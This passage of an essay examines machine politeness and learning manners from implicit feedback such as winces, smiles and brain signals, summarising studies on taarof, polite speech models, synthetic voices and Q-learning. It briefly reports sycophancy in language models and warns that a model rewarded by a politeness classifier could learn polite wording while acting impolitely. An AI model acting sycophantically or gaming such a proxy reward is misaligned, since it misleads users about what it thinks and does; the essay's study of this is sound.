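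For a machine, even the values of the formula's factors are unclear. An owner has almost complete power over her assistant, so the formula calls for great deference. Yet one person interviewed for *Should robots be polite?* (Lumer and Buschmeier, 2023) said that someone who buys a robot for a task doesn't need it to be especially polite.

### Japanese, Chinese and Persian objections

Brown and Levinson claimed universals in their subtitle and drew on three unrelated languages: English, Tamil and Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico. Critics soon objected that the speaker in their theory, who calculates how best to protect two individuals' wants, is Western. Yoshiko Matsumoto and Sachiko Ide argued in the late 1980s that much Japanese politeness involves no such calculation. A Japanese speaker has to choose between plainer and politer verb forms even to say that today is Saturday, which imposes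 on nobody. Her choice shows that she recognizes her place in relation to the hearer, which Ide called discernment. Gu Yueguo added in 1990 that a Chinese host who keeps pressing an invitation is being warm, and that the guest does not normally take this as a threat to his freedom.

Defenders of the theory reply that the formula can accommodate honorifics. Atsushi Fukada and Noriko Asato argued in 2004 that a hearer's great power or distance makes the weight high even when the remark itself imposes nothing, and that this is when Japanese speakers use honorifics. The reply about Chinese hospitality is that, under the theory, each culture determines what counts as an imposition. These replies work, but if each society sets its own values in the formula, the theory describes what people everywhere care about and predicts little about what they will do.

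*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) describes Persian *taarof* as ritual politeness in which people often do not mean what they say. When an Iranian taxi driver tells a passenger to be his guest this time, for example, the passenger should insist on paying. The researchers wrote 450 role-play scenarios. Custom calls for taarof in 70 per cent of them, and in the rest it would be out of place. In one of the latter, an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting, and the chief executive would give offence by declining it. Five language models from 2024 replied to the scenarios in English. GPT-4 then judged whether each reply met the researchers' expectation for that scenario, which they had drawn from academic and cultural sources. Its judgements agreed with human ones on 94 per cent of a sample of 50.

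The models' replies met the expectation 76 to 93 per cent of the time when taarof was out of place, but only 34 to 42 per cent of the time when custom called for it. In a smaller test with 11 people in each group, native speakers met the expectation in 81.8 per cent of the cases that called for taarof, people of Iranian heritage in 60 per cent and non-Iranians in 42.3 per cent.

Gohari Sadr and colleagues also ran the replies of one model, Meta's Llama 3, through Polite Guard, an Intel classifier that sorts text by politeness. It classed 84.5 per cent of them as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7 per cent met Persian expectations where custom called for taarof. The model typically accepted an offer at once or made a direct request. The gap is better explained by the classifier measuring polite wording than by a difference between politeness and cultural appropriateness. A passenger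 can thank a driver warmly and still be impolite by leaving without paying. An assistant trained with the classifier's score as its reward could likewise learn to use polite words while behaving impolitely.

When the researchers put the scenarios in Persian, GPT-4o's score rose by 33 percentage points, so it had knowledge of taarof that the English version did not bring out. Training on pairs of better and worse replies raised Llama 3's score from 37.2 to 79.5 per cent on scenarios it had not seen, close to the native speakers' score. But that training used explicit feedback, and each test consisted of a single reply, whereas real taarof takes several rounds and the passenger also has to sense when the driver means it.

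The Persian case is compatible with the idea of face. In the scenarios, people are expected, for example, to decline an offer of help at first so as not to cause trouble, which is a concern for the other person's negative face. They are also expected to play down compliments. An outsider can understand these concerns once someone explains them, but could not have worked out the ritual from them. One non-Iranian participant, playing a guest whose host kept insisting they take a piece of chocolate, replied, "Excuse me? I said no!"

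In the early 2000s, Gino Eelen and Richard Watts raised a more radical objection, that participants themselves dispute what is polite. People often quarrel about whether a remark was considerate or patronizing, and a theorist who defines politeness in advance takes sides. But the people quarrelling still agree that the question is whether the remark showed proper regard, so a theorist can define politeness as showing proper regard without deciding every case. The objection does rule out a fixed list of polite phrases, and it fits the finding that even native Persian speakers departed from the expected reply in nearly a fifth of the cases.

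### What to say about a bad poem

Face explains why people soften criticism, but not how they choose their words. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, proposed a mathematical model of the choice. Bob has recited a bad poem and asks Ann how it was. Ann wants to inform him, to make him feel good, and to come across as someone with a certain balance of honesty and kindness. Each possible remark w gets the score

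U(w) = a·ln P(s | w) + b·E(V | w) + c·ln P(φ | w) − cost(w)

Here s is the rating Ann thinks the poem deserves, from 0 to 3 hearts, and P(s | w) is the probability Bob assigns to that rating after hearing her remark. E(V | w) is the number of hearts he then expects. The balance Ann wants to project is φ, and P(φ | w) is the probability Bob assigns to her having that balance. The weights a, b and c set how much each goal matters, and the model penalizes longer remarks. When Bob interprets what Ann says, he allows for the chance that she is just being nice.

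Suppose the poem deserves 0 hearts. This example uses made-up values for Bob's beliefs and leaves out the cost. It uses the weights Yoon and colleagues estimated for people trying to be both informative and kind: 0.36 for informing, 0.11 for kindness and 0.54 for appearance.

| Remark | Probability of 0 hearts | Hearts Bob expects | Probability that Ann is balancing both | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
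| "It was terrible" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.27 |
| "It wasn't terrible" | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.6 | −0.71 |
| "It was amazing" | 0.05 | 2.6 | 0.2 | −1.66 |

The middle score is 0.36·ln 0.2 + 0.11·1.3 + 0.54·ln 0.6 = −0.579 + 0.143 − 0.276 = −0.712. This is the highest of the three, so Ann will probably say that the poem wasn't terrible. The model gives each remark a probability proportional to exp(αU), where α is how strictly she follows the scores. With α = 3, the probabilities are about 15, 80 and 5 per cent. If we drop the third goal and keep the other two weights, the scores are −0.03, −0.44 and −0.79, and the blunt remark scores highest. The indirect remark is neither the most informative nor the most flattering, but Ann prefers it because it lets Bob see that she cares about both.

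Yoon and colleagues tested the model on 202 people in the United States. The participants read scenarios like this one and chose what the speaker would say from eight remarks, each combining "It was" or "It wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". When the speaker wanted to be both informative and kind about bad work, participants more often chose a remark with "wasn't". The data were at least 50,000 times more probable under the full model than under the next best version, which left out kindness. Appearance had the largest weight whether the speaker wanted to be informative, kind or both, although the instructions never mentioned it. A real critic has more than eight remarks to choose from and can praise a single metaphor, for example, so the exact weights may not apply to ordinary conversation.

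The model separates politeness from kindness neatly. If Ann cared only about Bob's feelings at that moment, she would call the poem amazing.

### Language models and voices

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, fitted the same equations to the choices of language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Versions that reasoned before answering leaned further towards appearing informative than versions that did not. Instructions to be informative, kind or both shifted the models in the expected directions, but much further than they shift people. Across the three instructions, the models' weights for informing followed the human pattern, but their weights for kindness and appearance did not.

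When Murthy and colleagues told the models to make someone feel good, the fitted weights were low for informing and for actual kindness, and high for appearing kind. They interpret this as a signature of sycophancy, in which concern for face overrides everything else. The weights summarize choices from a short list of remarks, so they cannot show that a model has such goals.

They also tracked two open models, Qwen and Llama, during training on preferences from people or other models. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training. The choice of feedback data had the expected effect, but the differences between the two models persisted. This suggests that a system's manners depend heavily on what it learned before feedback training. However, the models were trained on the data only once, and more training might have narrowed the gap.

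Politeness depends on tone as well as wording. People tend to speak more slowly when they want to be polite, and Rabin, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) tested whether synthetic voices do too in *Do AI Voices Learn Social Nuances?* They had 22 voices from Google and OpenAI read a 105-word script ten times "politely and formally" and ten times "casually and informally". Every voice was slower on average when reading politely, and the difference was statistically significant for all 11 Google voices and 8 of the 11 from OpenAI. One Google voice took 48 seconds to read the script politely and 33 seconds to read it casually.

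The voices probably learned this rule from recordings of people, since nobody is likely to have programmed it. But the instructions combined politeness with formality, so formality alone may explain the slower pace. The researchers also specified which style the voices should use, whereas the assistant at the dinner party would have to recognize when to be polite. A voice that takes 15 seconds longer to deliver a short message may also make a busy listener impatient.

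### Correct conduct or real regard

A voice that gets the words, the tone and the moment right may be polite, or it may only produce the outward signs of politeness. The philosopher Cheshire Calhoun argued in *The Virtue of Civility* (2000) that civility consists in displaying respect, tolerance or considerateness, not merely having these attitudes. Others have to be able to recognize the display, so civil people must use shared conventions. Sarah Buss, also a philosopher, argued in *Appearing Respectful* (1999) that manners matter morally because people use them to directly acknowledge one another as worthy of respect. Both consider outward conduct central, and both think it matters because of the regard it expresses.

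A nurse who is courteous to a patient she cannot stand is being polite, and we may admire her more for it. If such conduct is enough for politeness, a machine can be polite today, and we can find out whether it is by watching what it does. But correct conduct in the cases we have watched may come from a rule that fails in others. In one taarof scenario, a woman offered to pay for dinner, and GPT-4o correctly insisted on paying, but explained that men customarily cover the meal, although the norm in that scenario has nothing to do with gender. Across matched scenarios, GPT-4o met the expectation 43.6 per cent of the time when the other person was a woman and 30.9 per cent when the other person was a man.

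On the inward account, politeness requires real regard for the other person. A swindler who charms a pensioner out of her savings has good manners in one sense, but he expresses a regard he does not have. If regard requires feeling, then a machine without feelings cannot be polite, however well it behaves. At most, its courtesy could express the regard of the people who made it. But those people have never met this host and her friends, so they can have only a general regard for them.

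The nurse's example suggests that regard need not be a warm feeling. She takes the patient's dignity seriously in deciding what to do, and would do so even if he were asleep and could not thank her. A machine could have regard in this thinner sense if the standing and freedom of the people affected reliably influenced what it did. Researchers could test this by varying whose standing is at stake while keeping the likely reactions the same. People who think regard requires feeling will still call the result an imitation, but it would be much more than a good record of pleasing people.

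### What people expect of a polite robot

In 2022, Lumer and Buschmeier interviewed 17 German speakers, mostly students, who tended towards the inward account. They first discussed politeness between people and then met a Furhat, a robot with a humanlike face. They recognized two kinds of politeness in people. One adapts to the individual, by listening or by sparing someone's feelings. The other follows learned rules, such as saying thank you, and resembles the discernment that Ide described in Japanese. They mostly expected only the second kind from the robot, at a constant level, since a robot has no bad days. Sixteen mentioned its lack of agency and 13 its lack of feelings. One said that the robot was not polite, though perhaps its programmers were.

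These predictions about robots may not reflect what participants wanted. Nine participants expected to be able to adjust a robot's manners at home, and one thought it should gradually drop its extreme politeness, as anyone who lived there would. The interviews took place months before the release of ChatGPT. After a short conversation with the robot, five of the 11 people who gave a clear answer said their expectations had changed. Lumer and Buschmeier also cite experiments in which people liked polite robots better, so what people say they expect is a poor guide to how they will respond.

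### A standard for premise 4

Premise 4 needs a standard that does not simply assume that machines have feelings, or that good manners are whatever pleases. Behaviour counts as polite here if it meets four conditions:

1. It protects people's standing or their freedom from imposition, and does not merely comply with a rule or make them happy.
2. The people concerned can recognize it as regard under the conventions they share, as the taxi driver can when the passenger insists on paying.
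3. It takes account of everyone whose face is at stake, including those who are absent or too tactful to react.
4. It depends reliably on their standing and freedom, so that it would change if these were at stake in a different way, even if nobody's reaction changed.

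## Implicit feedback and what a reaction reveals

To protect people's standing and freedom, an assistant has to find out when they are at stake. If premise 2 is right, people's reactions can help, because they carry information about what is appropriate. How much a reaction reveals depends on what kind of reaction it is and who is reacting.

### Which reactions are implicit?

A reaction is explicit feedback if the person meant it to rate or teach the system, and implicit feedback otherwise. Pressing a thumbs-up button is explicit feedback, and so is a deliberate frown meant for the robot to see. A camera may not be able to distinguish a deliberate frown from a spontaneous one, but the deliberate frown is different evidence because it shows what the person wants the robot to learn. Cui and colleagues warn that people who know a system adapts to their reactions may change them to manipulate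 it. A guest who wants the assistant switched off could wince at everything it does.

If one guest frowns at another to say "did you hear that?", the frown is deliberate but still implicit feedback, because she does not intend it for the assistant. In a Yale doctoral thesis, *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users*, Candon (2026) defines implicit feedback more narrowly, as signals that people convey inadvertently, which would exclude this frown. The wider definition suits a dinner party better, because many of people's facial expressions in company are partly meant for one another.

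A user's next message can give explicit or implicit feedback. A user who writes "No, I meant my brother's birthday" is correcting the system, so her message is explicit feedback. If she just rephrases her question, she is trying to get an answer, and the rephrasing is implicit feedback. Developers of language models can use such rephrasings as training data.

The host's return the next day counts as implicit feedback only if the assistant's behaviour influenced it. The host may come back just because the assistant controls the heating. If the host would have returned however the assistant behaved, the return carries no information about its behaviour.

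The definition also matters for interpreting experiments. In several earlier studies of learning from faces, participants knew they were supposed to teach with their expressions. Cui and colleagues said only that they were recording participants' reactions "for research purposes", so the reactions were closer to those of someone watching a robot vacuum at home.

### What each channel can carry

| Channel | What it can carry | What it leaves open |
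|---|---|---|
| Face | Quick signs of pleasure, displeasure or surprise | What caused the expression, and whether it is for show |
| Gaze | What or whom someone is attending to | Whether they approve of it |
| Posture and distance | Interest, withdrawal, readiness to be approached | Whether the cause is the system or an uncomfortable chair |
| Laughter | That something was funny, awkward or unexpected | Whether the person is amused, embarrassed or mocking |
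| Silence | That nobody thought it right or worthwhile to object | Whether they approve, are being tactful or did not notice |
| Brain signals | That someone noticed an error, even if they hide it | Whether the error was a social one |
| Later use | An overall verdict on days or weeks of behaviour | Which behaviour earned it |

The channels also differ in speed. A wince may come within a second, a change in the brain's blood flow takes several seconds, and a decision to stop using the assistant may take weeks. The longer the delay, the more actions the person could be reacting to, which makes credit assignment harder.

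### A reaction as a noisy choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a single way to interpret very different kinds of human behaviour. They treat each one as a choice from a set of options, in which people are more likely to take an option the more reward it brings. In its simpler form, the formula is

P(c | r, C) = exp(β·r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β·r(ψ(c′)))

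where the sum runs over every option c′ in C.

C is the set of options the person had, which usually nobody has listed, and c is the one she took. The reward function r scores each course of robot behaviour by how good she considers it, and the robot has to infer r. Since r applies only to robot behaviour, each option, such as a word or gesture, has to be translated into the behaviour that corresponds to it. ψ, which Jeon and colleagues call the grounding function, does this. β measures how closely her choices follow the reward. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost always takes the best option. The exponential function, exp, makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

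Suppose the host pulls the plug while the assistant is reading her message aloud. She wants it to stop and is not trying to teach it anything, so this is implicit feedback. Pulling the plug means silence for the rest of the evening, while doing nothing would have let the assistant read to the end. In a made-up example, silence is worth 0, reading on is worth −2 if she minds and +2 if she doesn't, and β is 1. The probability that she pulls the plug is then 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88 if she minds and 0.12 if she doesn't. If the assistant had considered both equally likely, it should now be 88 per cent confident that she minds.

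Jeon and colleagues apply the formula to demonstrations, physical corrections, spoken instructions and even the state of a room, since shoes lined up at the door suggest that somebody wants them there. Their examples do not include facial reactions, and the closest is reward and punishment. They cite evidence that people judge a robot relative to their expectations, so they interpret a punishment as a preference for the behaviour the person expected over what the robot did.

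This formula predicts too many winces when nothing unusual happens. If the assistant does exactly what the host expected, wincing and not wincing correspond to equally good behaviour, so the formula gives each a probability of one half. That makes sense for someone who has to press one of two buttons, but people wince at unremarkable events far less often than that. A version for faces needs an extra term that makes a neutral expression the default.

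The formula also assumes that the person's choice depends only on how good the robot's behaviour is. But a host may keep smiling to spare her guests' feelings, which r leaves out. Jeon and colleagues suggest learning from which type of feedback a person chooses, since someone who switches a robot off has decided not to correct it. By the same reasoning, if a host only winces, an assistant could conclude that she didn't mind enough to speak, when she was being tactful. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

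### What one wince is worth

For winces it is simpler to estimate directly how often they follow good and bad behaviour. Suppose the assistant interrupts dinner with a reminder, and the prior probability that this was inappropriate is 0.3. The host winces after 40 per cent of inappropriate acts and 10 per cent of appropriate ones. If she winces, Bayes' rule gives

P(inappropriate | wince) = (0.4·0.3) / (0.4·0.3 + 0.1·0.7) = 0.12/0.19 ≈ 0.63

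Out of 100 such interruptions, 30 are inappropriate and lead to 12 winces, while 70 are appropriate and lead to 7. So 12 of the 19 winces follow inappropriate interruptions. Of the 81 interruptions without a wince, 18 are inappropriate, so the absence of a wince lowers the probability that an interruption was inappropriate from 0.30 to about 0.22.

A wince is stronger evidence here than its absence. It multiplies the odds that the interruption was inappropriate by 4 (40 divided by 10), whereas no wince multiplies them by two thirds (60 divided by 90). If the host's reactions on different evenings are independent, it takes between three and four interruptions without a wince to cancel one wince. These calculations depend on the two percentages, so the assistant needs a way to obtain them.

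### Reading faces

In 2020, Cui and colleagues tested whether a machine could learn how well a simulated taxi was doing from the faces of people watching it. Seventeen people watched the taxi drive around a grid, and their pay depended on its earnings. It gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The payment gave people a reason to care and gave the researchers a known answer to compare the reactions with.

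The six researchers first tried the task themselves. They watched the recordings with the three kinds of object disguised and ranked the objects by value. Random guessing would put half the pairs in the right order. They averaged about 60 per cent, and only one, at about 78 per cent, did clearly better than chance.

They then trained a neural network on facial and head movements around each event, including a short period afterwards because some reactions come late. The network ranked the objects significantly better than chance on new recordings of the same people. In a live test with ten new people, the taxi used their reactions to update its beliefs about the objects, and with nine of the ten people it earned more than a taxi driving at random would have. The network also worked to some extent on a different task, in which a robot sorted cans for recycling. When the researchers pooled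 the reactions of everyone who watched, the resulting ranking of eight runs had a correlation of 0.70 with the true ranking.

All these results are about task success. The participants also had nothing to do but watch, and they all wanted the same outcome. At a dinner party, people are busy with one another, and the host and guests may want different things. Software for reading faces has probably improved since 2020, but even better software cannot recover information that people's faces don't show.

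People's reactions also change as they get used to a robot. In the first of two sets of recordings in *REACT* (Candon, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024), 72 people played six games of Space Invaders with a small humanoid robot called Nao and gave it feedback by pressing keys. In the third and fourth games, the robot crossed to the player's side of the screen three times to help. Players' faces moved less during the last visit in game 4 than during the first in game 3. They also moved less in games 5 and 6, but the robot came over only once in those games, after finishing its own side, so this difference may have another cause.

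In the second set, 40 people sat for a robot photographer that told jokes and asked them to smile. Their expressions became livelier before each photograph but slightly more muted over the whole session, though the overall trend was weak. Candon and colleagues analysed how expressive people were, not whether their faces revealed task success or social appropriateness. Still, if reactions fade with familiarity, an assistant that kept using the percentages from its first week would be too optimistic, wrongly concluding that a host who had got used to being interrupted no longer minded.

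A study in Candon's thesis comes closer to manners, because it concerns when people want help. In an online version of the game, 194 people each played with two computer-controlled partners. One came over to help early, and the other came only after finishing its own side. Afterwards, 116 people preferred the late helper, 50 preferred the early one and 28 had no preference.

Candon compared how well four types of classifier predicted these preferences, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing in the right proportions scores 0.33. With survey answers alone, the classifiers scored 0.50 to 0.52. Adding data on faces, gaze and head movements raised three types to between 0.54 and 0.56 and lowered the fourth to 0.47. Adding information about the game as well produced the best score, 0.60.

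The improvement from facial data is small and may be partly luck, because Candon reported the best result from many versions of each classifier, and far more versions had facial data than lacked it. Every version also included the survey of how much players liked the partner's behaviour, so we can't tell from this study how well facial data would do alone. The study measured personal preference. This is closer to appropriateness than a taxi's earnings are, because unrequested help can be an imposition, but a player can prefer the late helper without thinking that the early one behaved badly.

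### Reading brain signals

People have much less control over their brain's responses than over their facial expressions. Many researchers use the error-related potential, a pattern in the brain's electrical activity that appears when someone notices an error. Electroencephalography (EEG) can record this pattern through electrodes on the scalp.

*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* shows how such a signal can become a reward. A neural network estimated the probability p that two seconds of EEG contained the error pattern, and the simulated robot arm received a reward of 1 − p in addition to its rewards for success and penalties for collisions. For most people, the network classified 70 to 90 per cent of the recordings correctly. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39 per cent of test runs on average. An arm trained with a detailed hand-made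 reward succeeded in 54 per cent, and one trained with only a sparse reward succeeded in none. The results varied a great deal.

However, the researchers trained this arm by replaying recordings from 12 people who had watched a robot make mistakes in an earlier experiment. Nobody watched the arm itself learn, so the result shows that feedback of this quality can train an arm, but not that people would produce such feedback while watching one slowly improve.

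Another technique, functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), uses infrared light to measure changes in blood flow in the brain, which lag behind the event by about five to seven seconds. Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance*, recorded 25 people while they watched or controlled a simulated robot, a lunar lander or the game Flappy Bird. The researchers labelled each action by comparing it with the choices of ten near-optimal policies, then trained classifiers to predict the labels from the brain data. One neural network scored 76.7 per cent with two labels and 72.2 per cent with three. Most of the classifiers did poorly on new people and new tasks. The researchers asked the participants who only watched to reflect on how well the agent was doing, so even these signals were less spontaneous than an everyday reaction such as a wince.

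In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) went on to use brain recordings from 21 people to help train a simulated robot to pick up and place a cube. The robot learned faster when the brain signal adjusted its estimates of how much reward each action would eventually bring, but adjusting the reward itself made little or no difference. The gains shrank as the researchers added noise to the signal, which suggests they came from the brain data rather than another feature of the method.

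All three studies measured how well the agent did its task. The cube experiment took its labels from near-optimal policies, so, as its researchers warn, the labels may not match the participants' own judgement. Nobody has such a policy for manners. It is also unclear whether hearing a private message read aloud produces the same signal as seeing a robot drop a cube. If the signal marks any violated expectation, an unexpected courtesy might produce it too. Few people would agree to wear an electrode cap at a dinner, even where the law allows a machine to infer their emotions.

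### Smiles, tact and silence

None of these studies tested whether reactions reveal what people find socially appropriate. They support premise 2 only indirectly, by showing that facial expressions and brain activity carry some information about whether an agent is doing what people want. Manners are likely to be harder to learn this way, for several reasons.

In 2019, Lisa Feldman Barrett and four co-authors reviewed the research on facial expressions of emotion and concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than they would by chance. But people express the same emotion very differently across cultures and situations, and individuals differ even in the same situation. Similar facial movements can also express different emotions. The first conclusion supports premise 2. The others mean that percentages from one group of people may be badly wrong for a particular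 host.

A smile can mislead an assistant about whether it acted appropriately. Cui and colleagues cite work by Ehsan Hoque, Daniel McDuff and Rosalind Picard on distinguishing frustrated smiles from delighted ones, and Candon cites evidence that people smile at a robot's mistakes. Suppose most people smile after 50 per cent of appropriate acts and 20 per cent of inappropriate ones. If the probability that an act was inappropriate starts at 0.3, a smile lowers it to 0.15. If this host smiles when she is embarrassed, so that her percentages are reversed, the same smile should raise it to 0.52. An assistant that used the general percentages for her would adjust its estimate in the wrong direction after every smile, and more smiles would make it more confident in the wrong conclusion.

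People may also hide their reactions out of politeness towards the machine. In 1999, Clifford Nass and colleagues reported that people rated a computer more favourably when they answered on that computer than when they answered on another one or on paper. This suggests that explicit feedback has its own bias, which partly supports using reactions instead. But someone who is polite to a computer in a questionnaire might also suppress a frown in front of it.

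The opposite problem is that people may not react to a machine at all. Candon cites research in which people gave fewer nonverbal signals to a robot when no other humans were present, and showed fewer physiological signs of emotion towards artificial agents than towards people. A host may therefore show little when she is alone, because nobody is there to see it, and more when she has guests, for their benefit.

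Silence is the most ambiguous reaction. Some people praise good behaviour and ignore mistakes, while others complain about mistakes and take good behaviour for granted, so their silences mean opposite things. Tact also makes reactions harder to interpret. Suppose a tactful host winces after only 15 per cent of inappropriate acts and, as before, 10 per cent of appropriate ones. Her wince raises the probability that an act was inappropriate from 0.3 to only 0.39, and the absence of a wince lowers it only to 0.29.

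The error grows if the assistant does not know she is tactful. After five interruptions without a wince, an assistant that uses the original 40 per cent would put the probability that interrupting is inappropriate at 0.05, whereas the host's true percentage would give 0.24.

### Getting to know one person's reactions

One reply to these objections is that an assistant can learn how each person reacts. Cui and colleagues expect that a system trained on a particular user would interpret that user's reactions better than a general one. The poor transfer between people in the 2025 fNIRS study also suggests that a system should be calibrated to each user. The assistant could start from general percentages and adjust them as it learned more about the host.

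But calibration requires cases where the assistant knows, independently of the host's reaction, whether it behaved badly. Cui and colleagues had such cases because they had set the value of each object themselves. At dinner, the host would sometimes have to say that an interruption was unwelcome, which is explicit feedback. Reactions can then reduce the amount of explicit feedback needed, but they cannot replace it entirely.

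Calibration may also take many inappropriate interruptions. If the host winces at 40 per cent of them, ten will usually produce between two and six winces, so the assistant's estimate could easily be anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent. The assistant would have to annoy her ten times to get even this rough estimate, and would then have to keep updating it, since her reactions may fade as she gets used to the assistant.

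A second reply is to combine several channels. Jeon and colleagues give the rule that if the reactions are independent of one another once we know the reward, their probabilities multiply. Suppose the table falls quiet after 30 per cent of inappropriate acts and 10 per cent of appropriate ones. Silence then multiplies the odds that the interruption was inappropriate by 3. The host's original wince multiplies them by 4, so the two reactions together raise the probability from 0.3 to 0.84.

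At dinner, however, the guests may have fallen silent because they saw the host wince. If the silence only follows from the wince, the assistant would be counting one reaction twice, and the probability should stay at 0.63. The assumption that reactions are independent is easier to defend when a participant sits alone in a laboratory than when people are watching each other's faces.

Combining channels should help more when they have different weaknesses. In another of Candon's studies, a person and a robot made pizzas together, and the robot learned the person's preferences from both their button presses and their actions while making the pizzas. Combining the two kinds of feedback improved the robot's estimates in simulations, and a test with 21 people showed a similar trend. The robot was again learning preferences about a shared task, but the feedback from a person's actions did not depend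 on how expressive their face was.

The assistant can also ask for feedback. In the Space Invaders experiment with the Nao robot, Candon found that players gave more feedback in the ten seconds after a reminder if it came just before the robot tried a new behaviour rather than afterwards. Players responded less when the robot reminded them again in the next game, so an assistant should save its questions for when it is about to change something. At dinner, though, even asking whether it is interrupting would interrupt. It could wait until the next morning to ask the host whether she had minded, but if Nass and his colleagues are right, she might be too polite to say that she had.

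## How robots and smart rooms have learned from people's reactions

Once the assistant has estimated whether the host minded an interruption, it needs a rule for using that estimate to change its behaviour. The most common rule in social robotics is Q-learning, according to *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021), a survey of experiments with physical robots and real users.

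### A value for each behaviour in each situation

Q-learning keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each pair of a situation s and an action a. The number estimates how much reward will follow, now and later, if the system takes that action in that situation and then acts as well as it can. After every action the system corrects the number:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

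Here r is the reward the system has just received, s′ is the situation that follows, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value in the table for any action a′ in that situation. As before, γ makes later rewards count for less. The expression in square brackets is the difference between the new estimate of the action's value and the old value in the table. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that difference the system adds to the old value in each update.

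Suppose three messages arrive while the host has guests. The assistant can read each one aloud or hold it back. The values of these two actions start at 0, and α and γ are both 0.5. The guests stay, so the situation does not change. The assistant scores a wince as −1 and a violent wince as −2.

| Message | Action | What happens | Calculation | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads it aloud | The host winces at this | 0 + 0.5·(−1 + 0.5·0 − 0) | Read aloud: −0.5 |
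| 2 | Holds it back | The host bites on a fishbone and winces violently | 0 + 0.5·(−2 + 0.5·0 − 0) | Hold back: −1 |
| 3 | Reads it aloud | The host winces at this | −0.5 + 0.5·(−1 + 0.5·(−0.5) + 0.5) | Read aloud: −0.875 |

The assistant learns the right lesson from the first message and holds the second one back. The fishbone then makes holding back look like the worse choice, so the assistant reads the third message aloud. The host winces again, but the value of reading aloud (−0.875) is still higher than that of holding back (−1), so the assistant reads the fourth aloud as well. Another wince lowers the value of reading aloud to about −1.16, and the assistant goes back to holding messages back.

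Such accidents should matter less over many dinners. If the host winces at her food equally often whatever the assistant does with her messages, the food lowers both values by the same amount on average and doesn't change which is higher. But this only works if the assistant tries both behaviours many times. A common method is to take the action with the highest learned value most of the time and a random one with probability ε. With two actions and ε at 0.2, an assistant that had correctly learned not to read messages aloud in front of guests would still read out one in ten. Designers can reduce ε over time, but the assistant would then be slower to discover that the host had changed her mind.

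A program learning a video game can lose thousands of games without upsetting anyone. A system learning manners could likewise practise on simulated people, but Akalin and Loutfi point out that simulating people requires a model of their behaviour and social norms. The system lacks that knowledge and is supposed to be learning it. A language model could now simulate the people, but Rai and colleagues found that such models expect confrontation where people expect restraint.

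### The robot dog experiments of 2008

Barraquand and Crowley's five 2008 experiments tested three changes to Q-learning. Three experiments used social factors to set the learning rate, one tested credit assignment, and one tested analogy between situations. According to Akalin and Loutfi, the learner was AIBO, Sony's robot dog, which could bark or play. A human teacher caressed it as a reward and tapped it as a punishment. Ritschel, Baur and André (2017), in *Adapting a Robot's Linguistic Style Based on Socially-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe the aim as learning which behaviour is polite in the current social situation.

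Barraquand and Crowley went on to propose learning from implicit feedback, but the caresses and taps in their experiments were explicit feedback, given to train the robot. The experiments tested what a system can do with reactions once it has them in a clear form, not whether it could learn from a wince instead of a tap. *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (2016) gives some reason for optimism. People teaching a robot by demonstration smiled and nodded when it got something right, and frowned or looked away when it made a mistake, though some were much less expressive than others and some reactions did not match what the robot had done.

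The first experiment used standard Q-learning, and the teacher gave less and less feedback over time. This is a problem because standard Q-learning treats the absence of feedback as a reward of 0. If reading aloud has a value of −1, α is 0.5 and we ignore later rewards, three readings without a reaction raise the value to −0.5, −0.25 and then −0.125. The system therefore loses most of what it learned, even though people's preferences haven't changed.

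Barraquand and Crowley therefore gave each pair of situation and action its own learning rate, which fell as the robot met the same pair again and was much smaller when there was no feedback. These changes helped the robot learn faster and forget more slowly. However, a low learning rate also makes settled habits harder to change. If α is 1/n on the nth occasion, the value is the average of all the rewards so far. At the twentieth dinner, a new reaction moves the value by only a twentieth of the gap between it and the new reward, so the host would have to object many times before the robot changed its habit.

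### Tying a reaction to an action

Suppose the assistant dims the lights, starts music and reads out a message, and then the host winces. Credit assignment means working out which of these actions the host was reacting to. Broekens (2011) describes the usual approach, in which the system passes a reward back over the sequence of actions that led to it. An eligibility trace does this by keeping a record of recent actions that fades with time. If the wince counts as −1 and the record fades by half at each step, reading the message aloud gets −1, the music −0.5 and the lights −0.25. If the host minded only the message, the music's penalty is undeserved, but its score can recover on evenings when it plays and no message follows.

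Barraquand and Crowley combined an eligibility trace with a rule of thumb that spread praise over a longer period than punishment. A smile would then also credit the music and the lights, whereas a wince would count mostly against the message. Akalin and Loutfi report that this method was more efficient than standard Q-learning.

Other researchers used knowledge of when people react. Tseng and colleagues modelled people's response times with a gamma distribution, a curve that rises to a peak and then falls off with a long tail, and their service robot collected more reward as a result. Weber and colleagues built a joke-telling robot that counted only the laughs and smiles between a joke's punchline and its end. This works because a comedian's audience reacts at a predictable moment and because laughter is what a comedian wants. People don't react to bad manners at a predictable moment, and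 a host may not realize until the next morning how much a guest heard.

These methods divide a reaction among the system's own actions, so they cannot handle a reaction with an outside cause, such as a fishbone. Broekens lists three unresolved problems: recognizing that a person's behaviour is feedback at all, using the feedback for learning, and doing so in real time. One partial remedy is to reward a change in the person's state instead of the state itself. If the guests were merry before the assistant spoke and are equally merry afterwards, it gets no credit for their mood. But a fishbone also causes a sudden change, so the assistant would still need to see what the guest was eating to identify the cause.

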